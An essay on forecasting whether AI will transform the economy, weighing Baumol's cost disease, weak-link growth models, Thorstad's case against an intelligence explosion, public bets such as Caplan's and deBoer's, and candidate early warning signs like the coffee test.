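Even if Caplan's 5% chance of success is right for a technology about which nothing else is known, a forecaster should adjust it for what the technology has already done. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. If technologies that eventually deliver are 20 times as likely as the others to have achieved as much as AI has by this stage, the odds become 20 to 19, or slightly better than even. The 20 is an invented number, and a sceptic might prefer 3, which would give about 14%. In either case, the base rate doesn't settle the question. One of Caplan's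 readers wrote that someone who always predicts failure will be right at least 95% of the time, but will miss every transformative technology until it is too obvious to ignore.

A sample of successful and failed inventions could test the everyday-problems argument directly, if the researcher recorded which ordinary problems were unsolved ten years before each success and at the same stage of each failure. Back pain and baldness would be on the list for electricity, the aeroplane and the bloodstream robots that never came into use. A problem that is on every list has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence either way. Sceptics need a problem that people tended to solve before the successes but not before the failures, and nobody has yet shown that any of their usual examples fits this pattern.

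## How the slowest step limits the whole economy

Sceptics can use everyday problems in their argument without treating them as warning signs. Haircuts, housework and sore backs belong to the large part of life that fast computing hardly reaches, much like the physical goods that deBoer contrasts with text and apps. If people cannot do without that part of life and machines cannot speed it up, it will hold back the economy however clever the machines become. This argument does not depend on everyday problems giving advance warning, and it is compatible with AI solving famous problems in mathematics.

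### Thinking is not the same as working

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made an early case for this view in *Thinkism*. He imagines people recognising a smarter-than-human AI on February 12, 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, asks what happens the next day, and answers "not much". Believers in the singularity had described an AI that learns to design artificial proteins within hours, orders some by email, and has the beginnings of a nanotechnology factory two days later. Kelly thinks they confuse intelligence with work. He calls their mistake "thinkism", the belief that enough thinking can solve any problem.

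Like Glyph, Kelly argues that reading and simulation cannot replace experiments, and he extends the point beyond medicine. He says physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

One of Kelly's readers replied that scientists already use detailed "digital twins" of the physical world, and that experimenting on a good enough model is a kind of thinking. That is true, but making a model good enough usually takes slow experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape quickly because it was trained on shapes that biologists had spent decades working out in laboratories.

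Kelly accepts that a smarter-than-human AI could exist well before 2045 and would speed up science. His argument rules out a transformation in two days but not one in twenty years, because he never estimates how long the necessary experiments would take in total.

Anthropic's chief executive does offer an estimate. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He also rejects an instant singularity. More pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes, and he lists five things that could similarly limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

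- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells, animals and people respond at their own pace.
- *Data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- *Complexity.* Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- *People.* Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials all slow things down.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

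Most of this list fits Kelly's argument, but Amodei still expects such an AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks a shortage of talent holds them back more than slow experiments do, because the same few researchers often make several of them, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI researchers could pursue many at once. Amodei is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for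 the results of others.

CRISPR is a good example of a delay that more insight might have shortened, but Amodei chose it in hindsight from ideas that worked. Nobody knows how many equally curious features of bacteria would have led nowhere, and an AI might have to investigate those too. He calls the tenfold speed-up a guess.

He is also optimistic about clinical trials. He argues that many are slow because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge trials to detect the benefit. He contrasts these drugs with the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which won approval in nine months. But the pandemic made those vaccines urgent and governments helped fund them, and a baldness drug would have neither advantage.

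Amodei expects that in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, people will gain full control over their weight and appearance, and AI will solve everyday psychological problems such as trouble focusing. Even if powerful AI had arrived this month, these results would not be due until the 2030s. Kelly and Amodei disagree sharply about the coming decades, but both would expect everyday problems to be unsolved today.

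### Why haircuts become more expensive

Services can slow down a whole economy much as experiments slow down science. Suppose a factory worker makes ten shirts a day and a barber gives ten haircuts, and both earn the same. Ignoring other costs, a haircut costs as much as a shirt. New machines let the factory worker make 100 shirts a day, and factory wages rise. The barber is no faster, but barbers will leave for the factory unless their pay keeps up, so a haircut now costs as much as ten shirts.

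Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Nobody in the example is worse off, since people can afford as many haircuts as before and far more shirts. But shirts are now so cheap that people spend little of their income on them, and producing them even faster would add little to the economy. Something similar has happened in rich countries. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that food and televisions have become relatively cheap, while health care and education take a growing share of people's income.

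Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply Baumol's idea to AI, which they treat as the latest stage in two centuries of automation. They conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not sped up. Power stations have become only modestly more efficient, partly because the laws of thermodynamics limit how much of their heat they can turn into electricity.

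### Weak links, with numbers

A weak link is a task that limits total output because other tasks cannot easily replace it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts the classic example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made some rubber seals, called O-rings, too brittle to stop a leak. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. The economist Michael Kremer named his theory of economic development after those seals.

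Most tasks are less critical than that. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one thing can replace another. If shirts become 1% cheaper compared with haircuts, and people respond by buying 0.5% more shirts per haircut, the elasticity is one half. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of about zero, because a second left shoe is no use without a second right one. When the elasticity between two inputs is below one, the scarcer input mostly determines how much can be produced.

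Take an economy with two equally important tasks, whose productivities are *a* and *b*, and an elasticity of one half. If workers stay where they are, output is the harmonic mean of the two:

output = 2 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

Both productivities start at 1, so output is also 1. If AI makes the first task ten times as productive, output rises to 2 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 1.82. Even if AI makes the first task infinitely productive, output only doubles. Average speed works the same way. If you drive the first half of a journey at 30 miles an hour, you can't average more than 60 however fast you drive the rest.

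The result depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a tenfold gain in one task | Output after an unlimited gain in one task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.55 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.16 | unlimited |
| 2 | 4.33 | unlimited |

Output also depends on whether workers can change tasks. If AI took over the first task completely and all its workers switched to the second, output would quadruple instead of doubling. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) studied 65 American industries and found that the Baumol effect is small if workers and capital can move freely, or if customers readily substitute one industry's products for another's. They estimate that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next decade. That would be a large gain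 for an economy that usually grows by about 2% a year, but far short of explosive growth.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, prefer an elasticity of 0.3 and get much smaller effects than most people would guess. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and even with an elasticity of 0.5, making everything software does infinitely productive would add only about 2% to output. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would add about 19% with an elasticity of 0.3 and more than triple output with an elasticity of 0.75.

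Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, whose value nobody knows well. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, object that arguments against rapid growth may need a lower elasticity than economists often report.

Inventions can also change the elasticity. Coey (2025), in *Beware arguments from cost disease*, notes that a live string quartet was Baumol's favourite example of a service that could not become more productive. Recordings have since become a good substitute for most listeners. Nurses and plumbers have no such substitute yet, but capable robots could become one, so an elasticity estimated from past data may be too low.

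### Will computing become unimportant or take over?

In Quiggin's account, the elasticity of demand for computing determines whether it becomes a cheap, minor part of the economy or sets the growth rate for most of it. Suppose the price of computing halves. If people respond by buying three times as much, they spend 50% more on it. If they buy only 1.5 times as much, they spend 25% less. Computing therefore becomes a larger part of the economy if the elasticity is above one and a smaller part if it is below one. Steady growth of about 3% a year would continue only if the elasticity stayed very close to one.

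In 2005 Quiggin thought it was slightly above one. In a comment on the 2012 repost, JW Mason replied that the data had settled the question and there would be no singularity. Mason's evidence was that the value of all computers in the United States had risen by only 3% between 2001 and 2011, while the value of all business equipment and software had risen by 39%.

Mason also suspected that official statistics push the measured elasticity towards one. Suppose companies sell a million computers at $1,000 each one year and do the same the next, and statisticians judge the newer ones to be 10% better. The official figures will then show the price falling by about 10% and the quantity rising by 10%, although customers bought the same number of machines for the same money.

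Computing is still a small part of the economy. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, from AI Frontiers, reports that business investment in computers and software peaked at about 4% of output, and that households spend many times more on restaurant meals than on computing. Jones's slides for a February 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, attribute this to weak links. Computers are everywhere, but their price has fallen faster than people have found new uses for them.

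Something can account for a small share of spending and still greatly improve people's lives. Coey points out that artificial light has become so cheap that its enormous benefits hardly show up in economic statistics, and he expects the same of much that AI produces. But in his simplest example, an economy that needs houses and computer code in equal amounts, infinitely productive programmers would only double living standards, because people would still have to build the houses. Cheap code could raise living standards much further only if it helped to build houses or replaced some of what people now want from other goods.

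### When the last weak links disappear

The same mathematics leads to a reply that is awkward for sceptics. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at a growing share of the economy while everything else stays the same:

| Share of the economy automated | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 | Output if the elasticity is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.35 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 100 | 7.2 |
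| 100% | unlimited | unlimited |

Most of the gain from automation comes at the end. With an elasticity of one half, automating 99% of tasks instead of 90% multiplies output by ten, the same factor as automating the first 90%. Someone living in a half-automated economy would see modest growth and many chores that still needed people, even if full automation were only a few years away.

Jones and Tonetti simulate how this might happen over time. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in the American economy in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In their model, automation helps people find new ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation. In one simulation, machines keep improving at their historical pace across private business, and in another, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Each simulation has three versions, in which machines eventually do every task, eventually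 do almost every task, or never do the last 3%.

At the historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The three versions are almost identical for 75 years, but then growth explodes if machines can do everything and falls to a very low rate if they can't. At the computer industry's pace, growth passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

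A backlog of everyday problems in 2026 is therefore compatible with either slow or sudden change. Economic growth is a little more informative. The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so the whole economy is not yet improving like the computer industry.

The accuracy of the simulations depends on data about which tasks machines had taken over and when. Jones and Tonetti got these data from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers across private business. If automation had gone half as fast as ChatGPT's data indicate, that minimum would be only 0.1 points.

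Some economists and forecasters think the model is too pessimistic. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve every task in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where a breakthrough would be worth the most. The model also leaves out AI that improves itself and the possibility of companies adding "digital workers" as quickly as they can buy computers. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones presented. Incentives do matter, but a large reward can go unclaimed for decades, as it has in the search for a baldness cure.

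Sceptics can reply that the last weak links may never disappear. Jones and Tonetti mention running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. If 5% of the economy always needed people, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people got better at those jobs. But by then, with an elasticity of one half, output would have risen twentyfold. That would be ordinary growth if it took two centuries, but a transformation if it took thirty years, even though some jobs still needed people.

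Erdil and Besiroglu think that if AI can do nearly everything, explosive growth by the end of this century is about as likely as not. That estimate already assumes that machines can do everyday tasks, so the everyday-problems argument gives little reason to change it.

### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

Many of the fastest scenarios also assume that AI will rapidly improve itself. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that AI may reach roughly human intelligence but doubts that it will then race far ahead. The philosopher has five objections:

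1. An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and a few suggestive arguments are not enough.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s it produced less than one.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If a program spends a tenth of its time on steps that nobody can speed up, it can never run more than ten times faster.
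4. Physical limits end most periods of rapid growth. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be implausible to call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad also warns against extending a curve too far. A well-known 1960 model implied that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but it is a little over 8 billion.

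Thorstad finds the opposing arguments weak. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people can design, since Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could not. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that each generation of AI will be as easy to improve on as the one before.

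These objections are strong against the idea that AI will become thousands of times more intelligent than people within months, but weaker against the idea that it will transform the economy. Steam engines and electric motors transformed economies without designing their own successors. Thorstad treats economic transformation as a separate question that deserves serious consideration.

Thorstad's evidence on research is also less discouraging than it appears. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, but chips kept improving at the same rate because companies spent far more and hired far more researchers. AI that can do research could supply much of the extra effort, at least for a while. How people measure progress can also affect whether it looks slow. Thorstad notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains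 in chess ratings, but each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten.

### What machines can do and how fast it spreads

Weak links give sceptics a good reason to expect AI's effects to spread slowly, but hardly any reason to doubt what AI itself will be able to do. The economist Kevin Bryan draws a similar distinction in an interview with the podcast Justified Posteriors. He tells policymakers that AI will be more capable than they expect, and thinks that people in California badly underestimate how long organisations will take to use it. He describes four stages of adoption:

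1. Individuals use the technology to do their existing tasks faster.
2. Organisations use it for their existing tasks.
3. Organisations take on new tasks that the technology has made worthwhile.
4. Suppliers, regulators and others outside the organisation change what they do as well.

Students and programmers reached the first stage with AI almost immediately. Bryan says he has not found a large, established organisation that has reached the third stage for anything important. Driverless taxis need the fourth stage, which is why people can ride in them in San Francisco but could not in Toronto, where Bryan works, when he spoke. In an older example from The Gradient, London pays its Underground drivers nearly twice the national median wage, although the technology to replace at least part of their work has existed for decades.

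Bryan also said that a proof of something like Navier–Stokes, which AI has since solved, would show that AI could do important research by itself. He reasoned that an AI capable of this could presumably help design better sensors, batteries and robots. But he added that even such a proof would not guarantee a sudden takeoff, because nobody has measured the bottlenecks in each field well enough to know which will matter.

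Not every unsolved problem is a bottleneck. Leaving baldness uncured would barely affect the economy. Back pain matters more, because it keeps people from working, and grading takes up time that teachers could spend on something else. But none of the three limits the rest of the economy as much as building, transport, energy or the care of the sick and the old. A sceptic who relies on weak links should use these sectors as examples instead, and ask how quickly machines are learning to do the work in them.

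AI could cause harm even while weak links limit its economic benefits. Jones points out that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can be very harmful. An AI that is superb at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it is any use at housework.

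## Better signs that a transformation is near

A forecaster who wants a better sign than baldness should choose it before she knows how it will turn out, so that she can't pick only failures. The sign should be likely to appear if a transformation is coming, unlikely to appear otherwise, and early enough to serve as a warning. Suppose she forecasts a 20% chance of a transformation within ten years, and a sign has a 60% chance of having appeared by now if one is coming and a 10% chance if not. Seeing the sign would raise her forecast to 60%, and not seeing it would lower her forecast to 10%.

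Few signs are that good. Bets are a convenient place to look for the ones that are, because both sides have to agree in advance on a measure, a date and a judge.

### Caplan's exams

Caplan made his bet about exams in January 2023 with Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research institute Epoch AI. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI of Barnett's choice. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades its answers as he would a student's. If it earns an A or A-minus on at least five, Caplan owes Barnett $500. If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can swap the exam for an older one.

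A few months after the original ChatGPT got its D, OpenAI's newer GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan wondered whether GPT-4 had learned the answers from his blog, so he gave it a new exam he had never discussed online, and it got the top score. In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), Caplan said he had won all 23 of his bets that had come due but would probably lose this one. The deadline is still two years away, and AI has improved a great deal since GPT-4.

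The bet is a poor test of whether a transformation is near, although it has clear terms and an umpire. GPT-4 got its A in the spring of 2023, and three years of ordinary economic growth followed. Exams suit LLMs because the questions and answers are all text, so a good mark was likely whether or not the economy was about to change. Caplan drew a similarly limited conclusion, telling The Guardian that AI's economic effects would be bigger and come sooner than he had thought, but that they could be ten times what he had expected and still not be huge.

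Caplan has since made a bet that tests transformation directly. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. At those odds, Karnofsky should take the bet if he thinks his chance of winning is better than one in six. Output would have to grow by about 7% a year to quadruple in 20 years, while growth of 3% would not even double it. A quadrupling would not be trivial, but by the time anyone measured it, the transformation would be well under way.

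### DeBoer's seventeen conditions

In February 2026 deBoer offered a $5,000 bet to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. DeBoer bet that the American economy would stay normal for three years. He chose economic statistics because terms such as AGI and the singularity let people "move the goalposts endlessly", in words that the economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes. DeBoer would win only if every one of 17 conditions held on February 14, 2029. They appear in full in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*:

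| Measure | What deBoer needs |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | 18% or lower |
| People aged 25 to 54 in the labour force | 68% or more |
| Jobs in any single official occupational category | None down by 50% or more |
| Economic output, after inflation | Between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level |
| Growth in labour productivity | No more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years |
| S&P 500 share index | Between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level |
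| Average inflation | Between −2% and 18% a year |
| Median profit margin of Fortune 500 companies | Between 2% and 35% |
| Five largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | 65% or less |
| Jobs in professional and business services | Down by no more than 35% |
| Combined jobs of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers | Down by no more than 45% |
| Median real wage in computing and mathematics | Down by no more than 60% |
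| Extra earnings of graduates over people who finished only high school | At least 30% |
| Gini coefficient (income inequality, from 0 to 1) | Below 0.60 |
| Income share of the top 1% | Below 35% |
| Wealth share of the top 0.1% | Below 30% |
| Median household income relative to the mean | Down by no more than 40% |

Alexander wanted ten years instead of three, and he and deBoer had not agreed in February, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). DeBoer saw the request for more time as the familiar trick of making a dramatic claim and retreating to a safer one when challenged.

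That seems unfair to Alexander, judging by the beliefs he published in June in *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026). He gave a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would exist by 2027, and a 25% chance that, once it existed, it would actually be doing half of those jobs within three years. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 6%. Someone with those beliefs could consistently refuse an even bet on three years and accept one on ten.

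In February, bettors on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, gave deBoer a 61% chance of meeting all his conditions. Kling also put the chance at about 60%, but expected many or all of the benchmarks to fall within six to eight years.

DeBoer could lose even if nothing transformative happens. The condition about occupational categories is the riskiest, because American statisticians track hundreds of narrow occupations and one of them, such as interpreters and translators, might lose half its jobs in an otherwise normal economy. Bettors in a separate Manifold market gave that condition only a 71% chance of holding. A pandemic or a war could also break several limits. Someone who appears to be deBoer commented under Kling's post that it was hard to set thresholds that a catastrophe unrelated to AI would not cross, since unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier.

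He could also win during an extraordinary boom, since output could grow by 10% a year for three years without exceeding its limit. The limit on productivity is tighter but still allows growth of 6% a year, more than four times the average of the past decade. Most of these statistics change only after companies have reorganised their work, so a win in February 2029 would be weak evidence about whether a transformation was coming in 2032.

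### Signs that should change before daily life

Measures closer to the technology should change sooner. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes four stages between an invention and its full effects. Researchers improve what AI can do, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Benchmarks measure the first stage, while economic statistics mostly measure the last.

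The length of the tasks AI can complete is one of the earliest signs, and it should rise years before daily life changes. If METR's estimate of this length keeps doubling every seven months from one hour in early 2025, it should reach about eight hours by the end of 2026, close to what agents now manage. On the same trend, it would reach a month of full-time work around mid-2029. However, the estimate comes mostly from software tasks, where a computer can check the result.

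The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this was roughly four months of progress in one step. The index should change well before daily life does. But nobody knows what score an AI would need to transform an economy, and both optimists and many sceptics expected scores to keep rising, so a lasting change in the trend would be more informative than another record.

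AI that speeds up AI research would be a stronger sign. Kevin Bryan told Justified Posteriors that he asks senior people at AI companies when an AI will make a discovery as important to building the next model as "Chinchilla", DeepMind's 2022 finding on how to balance a model's size against its training data. He said their answers range from 2027 to 2029. If 2030 passes without such a discovery, people who expect an intelligence explosion should become less confident.

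Outsiders could also watch how AI companies use their own products. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster then at the funder Open Philanthropy, discusses what would change Narayanan's mind about slow adoption. Cotra asked him to imagine that AI companies were letting AI lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money. He said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views. This evidence would also appear early, because these companies understand the technology and have strong reasons to use it.

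Cotra then described a general assistant that could send emails, book flights and work well enough for Narayanan to want it. Narayanan replied that it would be a big shift if one appeared in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's Dots can already do some of this, so the sign has partly appeared within that period. Reliability is the harder part, and we can't tell from a product launch whether people trust Dots enough to use them without checking the results.

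Long-term interest rates might also give a warning, since lenders have to think decades ahead. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect AI to kill them. If either belief became common, real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) should rise before daily life changed. Ten-year real rates in the United States were around 2% in 2025, which suggests that investors did not expect an upheaval.

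Interest rates are an imprecise measure, however. In a simple version of the standard model, a 20% chance that annual growth jumps from 2% to 20% halfway through the next decade raises the ten-year rate by only a little over one percentage point. By comparison, real rates rose by about three points between 2021 and 2023 because central banks fought inflation.

### Signs that change along with the economy

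Revenue shows whether customers find AI worth paying for, which benchmarks cannot. It should rise before most people's lives change, because companies usually buy a tool before reorganising around it. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025, according to a figure quoted in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd. That would have to grow about thirtyfold to equal a tenth of American output. Revenue could also rise without any transformation, because of advertising or a bubble among companies buying from one another.

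Surveys of adoption are harder to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, which *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes, cited a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In autumn 2025, only about one American business in ten told the Census Bureau that it used AI to produce goods or services. The share of people who have ever tried AI will soon be too high to help forecasters much. Hours of use are a better measure, and should rise shortly before or during a change in daily life.

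Productivity should rise later still. American labour productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the past decade, according to TBPN Digest. But one good year can have many causes, and in November 2026 the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. Spending on construction counts towards output even if the data centres never produce anything useful, so forecasters should not mistake the building boom for the transformation itself.

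The economist William Nordhaus (2021) combined several such measures in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He reasoned that if computing were about to take over the economy, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be earning a growing share of income, and information technology should make up a growing share of all capital. A few of the trends he examined pointed that way, but most did not, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. The data centre boom, which Furman ranks among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, should raise information technology's share of capital, but that could happen before daily life changes. A sustained acceleration in productivity, which has not yet appeared, would probably come at about the same time as changes in daily life.

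### Does low use mean low ability?

A forecaster who sees that businesses use AI for only a small part of their work has to decide what is holding it back. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption however fast AI improves. They point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the cost of not modernising it is enormous. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. They say the world in 2027 will look much like it did in 2025.

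One reason for the delay is that AI has to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, where mistakes can be expensive. Narayanan told Cotra that this helps explain why AI research assistants were more useful than shopping agents. A user can ignore a bad paragraph in a report, but may have to pay for a flight that an agent booked by mistake.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls this kind of explanation "cope". He borrows an argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly without anyone redesigning it for them. An AI with human abilities should be even easier to employ. It could read all of a company's files in minutes, and an employer with one good AI worker could copy it instead of risking a bad hire. Patel concludes that if companies aren't rushing to employ AI this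 way, it can't yet do most of their work.

Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that they could easily train a model for that. Patel argued that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody will build a separate training programme for every small task in every job. A human assistant would learn the task from a few corrections.

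Patel also cites revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he wrote that AI companies' revenue was too low by a factor of 10,000. He exaggerated, since 10,000 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue would exceed the output of the whole world. The gap has since narrowed to a factor of a few hundred. Patel had expected AI to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and in July 2026 it was already approaching that, at $100 billion a year. By his reasoning, such fast growth should mean that the missing abilities are arriving sooner than he expected.

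Patel's comparison with immigrants works best for jobs that anyone is allowed to do. A foreign doctor often has to requalify before treating patients, however skilled she is, and England's rule against AI as a sole marker would apply even if the AI marked perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore more convincing about medicine, schools and government, while Patel is more convincing about ordinary office work, particularly because programmers adopted AI very quickly once it could write useful code.

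AI companies are the fairest test of the two views because they face few of the usual obstacles. If they still need people for routine accounting and customer support after trying hard to automate that work, AI probably can't do it. If they automate most of it while hospitals and banks do not, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, low adoption is evidence that the transformation will be slow, though not that AI lacks ability. If Patel is right, it shows that AI lacks an important ability today, but adoption could jump with little warning once AI gains it. Patel expects AGI within a decade or two. A commenter on his essay argued that it could come sooner, because AI that can't learn on the job might still speed up the research needed to fix that.

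### How well people have forecast AI

Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts, published in October 2026, found that the general public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. Forecasts of FrontierMath scores were also much too low.

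Forecasts of AI's wider effects have a different record. Bryan told Justified Posteriors that computer scientists at an AI company once asked him and other visiting economists how much AI would add to productivity. The economists said less than 1% a year through 2030, and Bryan thinks they have been right so far. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar split in a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, another writer of *AI 2027*, tried to predict the world up to 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that overall he did not get even the direction of its social effects right, which he has conceded.

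A forecaster should therefore give predictions of rapid technical progress more weight than most people did in 2024, without assuming that the economy will change equally fast. Both records are short, and it is much easier to be right about 18 months of test scores and revenue than about when AI will match people at everything.

Forecasts on that larger question still differ by about twenty years. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute reported in June that, assuming this happens this century, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047.

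Part of the gap exists because the questions differ. An AI could count as AGI for Hassabis but fail the institute's test by falling short of a top professional in a few occupations. The panel also answered before AI solved Navier–Stokes, and some members might give earlier dates now. On the other hand, Hassabis runs a company that benefits when people believe AGI is close, and the panel's dates would be even later if they included the possibility that it doesn't arrive this century. Todd's results are a reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late, but they can't show by how much.

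### Everyday tests worth watching

Some everyday problems would be good signs that a transformation is near if AI solved them. Solving them should require no clinical trial or change in the law, and it should be obvious whether the AI has succeeded. They should also require an ability that would be useful across much of the economy.

Bryan recommends the coffee test, which he thinks comes from the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. To pass, a robot must enter three homes it has never seen, find the coffee and a mug, and make coffee in each. Almost any adult could do this. The test's inventor reportedly said that no machine would ever pass, but in surveys Bryan describes, the most common answer from researchers about when one will pass is now the early 2030s.

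The homes have to be unfamiliar because a company can train a robot in the company's own kitchen until it works there. The robot also has to work without a remote operator. Patel points out that people can learn to steer today's robots through useful chores with very little training, so the hardware is already fairly good. The robots lack a person's ability to learn quickly. A robot that could cope alone in an unfamiliar kitchen might have some of that ability, which would also be valuable in workshops, hospitals and building sites.

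A company could still pass this test by collecting coffee-making data from thousands of homes and building a robot that is good at little else. To prevent this, outsiders could choose the chore after the company had finished training the robot. Bryan's fence-post test is somewhat similar. On a Saturday morning, the owner of a general-purpose robot tells it to dig a hole for a fence post in the back garden, then goes back to sleep. Bryan thinks robots are still quite far from doing this at a reasonable cost.

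If a robot passed a strict version of the coffee test in 2028, several years before most researchers expect it, forecasters should substantially raise their odds of a rapid transformation. If every robot failed that year, they should lower their odds only a little, because researchers already predict that. If robots still failed in 2036, that would be much stronger evidence that physical work will hold back the economy.

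AI could change office work long before it can do physical work such as digging, so forecasters also need a test that doesn't involve robots. Cotra suggested an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said that would be "super convincing", because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. Planning a wedding involves months of messages, changes of mind and non-refundable deposits. An agent that could do this, even at a very high price, could give forecasters several years' warning before cheap ones arrive.

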